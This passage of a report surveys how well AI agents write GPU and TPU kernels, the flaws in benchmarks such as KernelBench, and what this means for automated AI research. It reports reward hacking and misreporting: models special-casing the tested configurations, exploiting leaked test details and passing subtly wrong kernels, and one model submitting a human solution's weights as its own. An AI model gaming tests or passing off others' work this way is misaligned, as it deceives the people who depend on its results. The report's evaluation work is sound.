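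In nine of the 16, the model had tuned the kernel only for the tested settings. For example, a kernel by Claude Opus 4.7 had a fast path for the one polynomial degree in the tests. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting code on that degree and 0.90 times as fast on another. Two kernels gave wrong answers on the new configuration, including one by Gemini that had scored 36.5x. Three relied on patterns in the test data. The last two were legitimate improvements, but the starting code was already close to the hardware's limit, which left little room for a speedup. Gallego had not prompted any model to game the test. But the task descriptions did ask for code that worked in general, so these count as failures in a way that GPT-5.5's 64-channel kernel does not.

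The true rate of tuning to the test was probably higher. Three task descriptions had revealed the final configuration by mistake, and in four cases a model wrote a special path for it and passed. When Gallego removed the information and reran those tasks, all four special paths disappeared.

A kernel can also fail when the code around it changes. In *FastKernels* (2026), agents wrote kernels for larger modules built from smaller parts. Of 71 kernels that had beaten production code, 26 (37%) gave wrong results once the smaller parts were agent-written too. Testing at random sizes helps with some of these problems. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), such a test caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24 and passed the other 15. The researchers had planted the faults themselves, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are in practice.

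### Which corrections apply to scores from early 2025

KernelBench scores from early 2025 lack these repairs unless the evaluators made their own. The leftover answers and the narrow inputs could only have let bad kernels pass. Launch overhead on small tasks could have raised or lowered a score. The slow baseline favoured kernels that used Tensor Cores, and it matters most on tasks dominated by matrix multiplication. The flawed tasks affect any average over the full 250 tasks, but they affect METR's less because METR had filtered many of them out. Removing tasks does not fix the order of the runs or the slow baseline.

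The percentages from Gallego, *SOL-ExecBench* and *FastKernels* come from other tasks and mostly from newer models, so they are poor estimates of how common cheating was in kernels from early 2025. Newer models are better at finding loopholes, but they can also write correct kernels more often, which makes loopholes less necessary.

These results can't be used to calculate a general factor for converting old scores into new ones. GPT-5.5's drop from 1.43x to 0.88x depended on which of its kernels used TF32 and which exploited positive inputs, and METR's agent used different models and wrote different kernels. To correct METR's average, someone would have to run METR's published kernels through the newer tests.

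## What AI agents can do with kernels by late 2026

By late 2026, agents could write kernels that were faster on average than expert code, even for attention, which is probably the operation kernel engineers have worked on hardest. The margins were small where the expert code was good, and the agents often had human help.

### Agents against expert code

In attention, a Transformer compares every token (a word or part of a word) in its input with every other. For 32,000 tokens, this gives a table of about a billion numbers, which would take up 2 GB of the GPU's main memory at 16 bits each. FlashAttention avoids storing the table by working through it in small blocks that fit in fast memory. Each generation of NVIDIA GPUs has needed a new version, which expert teams spend months developing. FlashAttention-3 is for Hopper chips such as the H200, and FlashAttention-4 is for Blackwell chips such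 as the B200.

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, had coding agents write an attention kernel for each of these two chips without using NVIDIA's libraries. The Hopper kernel averaged 1.16x the speed of FlashAttention-3 over 182 configurations. The Blackwell kernel averaged 1.46x the speed of FlashAttention-4 over the 124 configurations that both could run. (All averages of speedups in this section are geometric means.)

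On Blackwell, however, NVIDIA's cuDNN library is faster than FlashAttention-4 on most of those configurations. Against the fastest kernel available for each configuration, the agents' speedup falls to 1.07x on Blackwell and 1.10x on Hopper, and their Blackwell kernel is slower on 61 of the 124. On eight configurations from production models, it is 1.02x as fast as the best alternative. Some of the largest gains came on very short runs, where FlashAttention's launch overhead accounts for part of the difference. The kernels cover only the forward pass, so they can't be used to train a model.

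*D2K-Bench* compares agents with experts on a wider range of work. Its 26 tasks come from systems that serve or train language models, and each has an expert kernel that the agent can't see. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, wrote kernels that averaged 1.15x the speed of the experts' kernels. The other four models' kernels were slower than the experts'. The comparison probably favors the agents a little, because they had access to the input sizes the benchmark would time, while much of the expert code has to serve many users.

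In *MaxKernel*, Google researchers Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 tasks, eight of which have kernels hand-tuned by experts. On those eight, the agents' best kernels averaged 2.69x the speed of code from the standard compiler, and the experts' kernels averaged 2.43x. (The paper's introduction gives 2.32x and 2.02x, which is a similar ratio.) The agents' lead depends on a single task, a form of attention called paged attention, where they reached 6.74x and the experts 2.41x. Without that task, the experts average 2.43x and the agents 2.36x. Eight kernels are too few to tell whether agents or experts write faster ones.

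| Source and model | Chip | Budget | Speed relative to expert code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliaro and colleagues, several models | H200 | 11,532 tool calls and 162 human messages across both chips | 1.16x FlashAttention-3; 1.10x the fastest kernel |
| Oliaro and colleagues, several models | B200 | As above | 1.46x FlashAttention-4; 1.07x the fastest kernel |
| *D2K-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra | B200 | 350 turns per task | 1.15x |
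| *D2K-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 | B200 | 350 turns per task | 0.59x |
| *D2K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol | B200 | 350 turns per task | 0.56x |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | TPU v6e | Five runs of five rounds per task | 1.11x |

### How much help the agents had

The attention kernels took seven weeks and 162 human messages. Most messages were a sentence or two, and none contained code. The agents made about 71 tool calls per message. But the person writing the messages knew computer systems well and used that knowledge to decide what the agents should measure next.

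In one session, for example, the agent had reached 1.02x the speed of FlashAttention-3 and concluded that it could go no further. It already had a profiler, but only after a question from the human did it profile the code around the kernel instead of the kernel itself. It found that the program was filling a block of memory on every call, which took 2 to 5 microseconds. Removing that step raised the average to 1.13x.

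Oliaro and colleagues had earlier built an agent that worked without a human. It used Claude Opus 4.8, cost $660 and stalled at about half the speed of FlashAttention-3, on the same 26 configurations where the steered agent reached 1.13x. This is weaker evidence for human steering than it looks, because each approach had only one run, the steered agent had already spent two days on a similar kernel, and its logs do not record which model it used. The unsteered agent was also oddly designed. A fixed program chose each optimization from a list of sixteen and started a new session for every step, so the model received earlier conclusions without the reasoning behind them.

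*D2K-Bench* gives a cleaner measure of what expert help adds, because each model attempted every task both with and without written guidance. One task comes from Muon, a method for training neural networks. The PyTorch code updates a matrix X, with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, five times:

R = XXᵀ, P = aI + bR + cR², new X = PX

Here a, b and c are given numbers and I is the identity matrix. R and P have only 4,096 columns, so they are much smaller than X. The experts' design multiplies the P matrices together first and applies the product to X twice instead of five times. By a rough count, this removes about a fifth of the arithmetic. The small matrices are also symmetric, so a kernel can compute half of each one and copy the rest, which brings the total saving to about half.

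The guidance explained ideas like this, along with lower-level techniques, but included no expert code. It raised the speed of Claude Opus 4.8's kernels from 0.59x to 0.99x that of the experts' kernels, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.56x to 0.86x. Claude Opus 4.8 could evidently write very fast code when given the right ideas and techniques. GPT-6 Astra's kernels were already faster than the experts' without the guidance, but still improved from 1.15x to 1.43x.

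### Why models can beat experts and lose to PyTorch

These results may seem inconsistent with KernelBench-Verified, where GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 0.88x the speed of PyTorch. The results differ partly because GPT-5.5 is an older model than GPT-6 Astra.

The models in KernelBench-Verified received no error messages or timings. Wang and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps on 50 TPU tasks. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct kernel for only 10 tasks, even with 100 independent attempts at each. A single agent that could compile, test and profile its code over five rounds typically solved 48, and the best of five such agents solved all 50. The kernels beat the compiler on 6 tasks without feedback, 22 with a single agent and 34 with the best of five. The effect on GPUs is probably smaller, since GPT-5.5 got nearly all of the simplest KernelBench tasks right without feedback.

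The average speedup also depends on how researchers count slow kernels. Wang and colleagues counted a kernel slower than the compiler's code as 1x, so their average of 1.62x over the 50 tasks could not have fallen below 1x. KernelBench-Verified instead counted slow kernels at their actual speed.

Some tasks also leave little to gain. On a plain matrix multiplication, the TPU agents and the human experts both reached 1.03x the compiler's speed. KernelBench has many tasks like this, while *D2K-Bench* chose tasks on which experts had already found large savings.

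The choice of baseline can affect the reported speedup even more. On *D2K-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 1.15 times as fast as the experts' but about 48 times as fast as the PyTorch reference code.

A large speedup over PyTorch is therefore hard to interpret without an expert kernel for comparison. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on KernelBench-Mega with an 18.71x speedup. Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 464* that it ran on an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation GPU, and that the baseline was optimized PyTorch. Fable wrote a megakernel, a single kernel that does all the work for each token the model generates, so the launch overhead occurs only once per token. The other high-scoring entries needed 4 to 14 launches.

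Writing a working megakernel is difficult because the parts of the GPU have to coordinate inside one program instead of starting afresh with each kernel. But the megakernel explains only a small part of the 18.71x. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 14.4x with several launches per token, so using a single launch added at most a factor of 1.3, and some of that may come from Fable using CUDA instead of Triton. GPT-5.5 reached only 4.34x on the same task, which suggests that models had improved a lot.

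### Where agents still fall short

Agents do worse when the code they have to beat is very good. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du et al., 2026) tested this on Arm CPUs, not GPUs, with a limit of 40 tool calls per kernel. The best agents averaged 2.74x the speed of ncnn, a general-purpose library, and 1.95x that of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. The best agent averaged 0.70x the speed of six kernels that Arm's engineers had tuned by hand.

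The same pattern appeared within llama.cpp. One of its simpler routines was only 1.3 times as fast as unoptimized code, and agents typically wrote versions six times as fast as llama.cpp's. Its kernels for multiplying compressed matrices were 25 to 29 times as fast as unoptimized code, and agents' versions typically ran at 0.57 to 0.69 times llama.cpp's speed.

Some models did worse on new hardware. Recent Arm chips have instructions, called SME2, that work on whole blocks of a matrix at once. Kernels that use them must be organized differently, and there is less existing code to learn from. When Huang and colleagues switched from older instructions to SME2, GLM-5.3's kernels fell from 0.46x to 0.21x the speed of Arm's kernels, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 0.21x to 0.09x. The relative speed of kernels from the two Claude models they tested stayed about the same. Claude Opus 4.8 used the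 new matrix instructions in 15 of its 18 final kernels, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro used them in one of 18.

A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse with access to the new instructions, reaching 0.14x with only the oldest instructions and 0.09x with all of them. This was mainly because it often abandoned the old instructions for a slower approach, or fell back on plain C after repeated errors. Arm's documentation helped, but mainly because the model went back to the old instructions. This also matters for GPUs because each generation changes how a fast kernel has to work. The Blackwell attention kernel shows that agents can handle such a change, at least with a human steering them.

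On longer projects, agents' failures had more to do with judgement than with coding. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 12 to 24 hours on H100 GPUs for each of 25 tasks, ranging from single kernels to complete training systems. Agents sometimes tested the wrong code. Qwen 3.8 Flash compared 20 versions of a kernel before noticing that every trial had run the same stored copy. Others stopped too soon. GLM 5.3 Flash declared a task finished, then improved its score by another 25% after an automatic prompt told it to continue.

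Agents also broke the rules in ways that the visible tests missed. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both wrote attention kernels that did two steps in the wrong order, but the resulting errors were well within the tests' tolerance. When asked to compress the memory a video model uses, Claude Opus 5.5 downloaded the human solution's weights and submitted them as its own. A second AI model, which checked each submission against the instructions, rejected all three.

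After that rejection, Claude Opus 5.5 developed a compression method that shrank the data by a factor of 19.9 on average, compared with 6.8 for the human method. Its videos were also closer to the uncompressed originals. So an agent that tries to cheat on a task may still be able to do it properly.

### From fast kernels to automated research

Clark calls kernel development "one of the fundamental input tasks" of AI research. He argues that as agents improve at it, they improve at building AI systems, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems make better versions of themselves. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Fable, but his argument doesn't depend on which company's model is best.

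Agents already write kernels that save a lab money. In *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously rewrote its production kernels. Together with the model's other kernel work, this cut the total cost of serving models by 20%, so the same money buys 1.25 times as much output. This saving is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score because it covers the whole system, not just the parts that agents are good at speeding up.

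But savings like this can't continue forever, because a kernel can't run faster than the chip allows. They are also smaller for the whole program than for the kernel alone. When Huang and colleagues put kernels written by Claude Fable 5.1 into llama.cpp, the kernels were about 1.5 times as fast as the ones they replaced. The program processed prompts 1.3 to 1.57 times as fast, but generated text only 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast.

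Agents may help research more by writing decent kernels for new designs than by improving the best existing ones. The Stanford lab behind KernelBench had worried that good architectures look bad when nobody has tuned their kernels. Agents could fix this. For Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, Wang and colleagues' agents cut the time of a training step from 84.5 milliseconds with ordinary code to 18.0. A researcher with that kernel could run nearly five times as many training steps in the same time, without waiting for an expert.

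Moving from writing kernels to doing research in general is a much bigger step, because a machine can't always check and time a research attempt as it can a kernel. Hu and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long. The best short run achieved 103% of the long run's score on single kernels, but only 77% on complete systems. With just two tasks of each type, these numbers are rough, but they suggest that repeated attempts can replace sustained work more easily on a kernel than on a larger project.

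In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how much coding agents were speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

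That 25% weakens the case for using kernel results as a guide to research ability, because serving code is the kind of work closest to kernels. It can be reconciled with OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten its production kernels if most serving code is harder to check than a kernel. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 94% of the time, which is enough if a test can identify the successful attempt. Code that has to work with live traffic and other programs often has no such test, so an engineer has to find the failures.

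The same figures partly support Clark on the direction of change. EconoTimes reports that in March the agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and that their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same seven months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI nonetheless maintained that "humans are still central to AI development". Completion rates on assigned tasks can't show how long that will remain true, because they don't measure the work of deciding which tasks are worth assigning.
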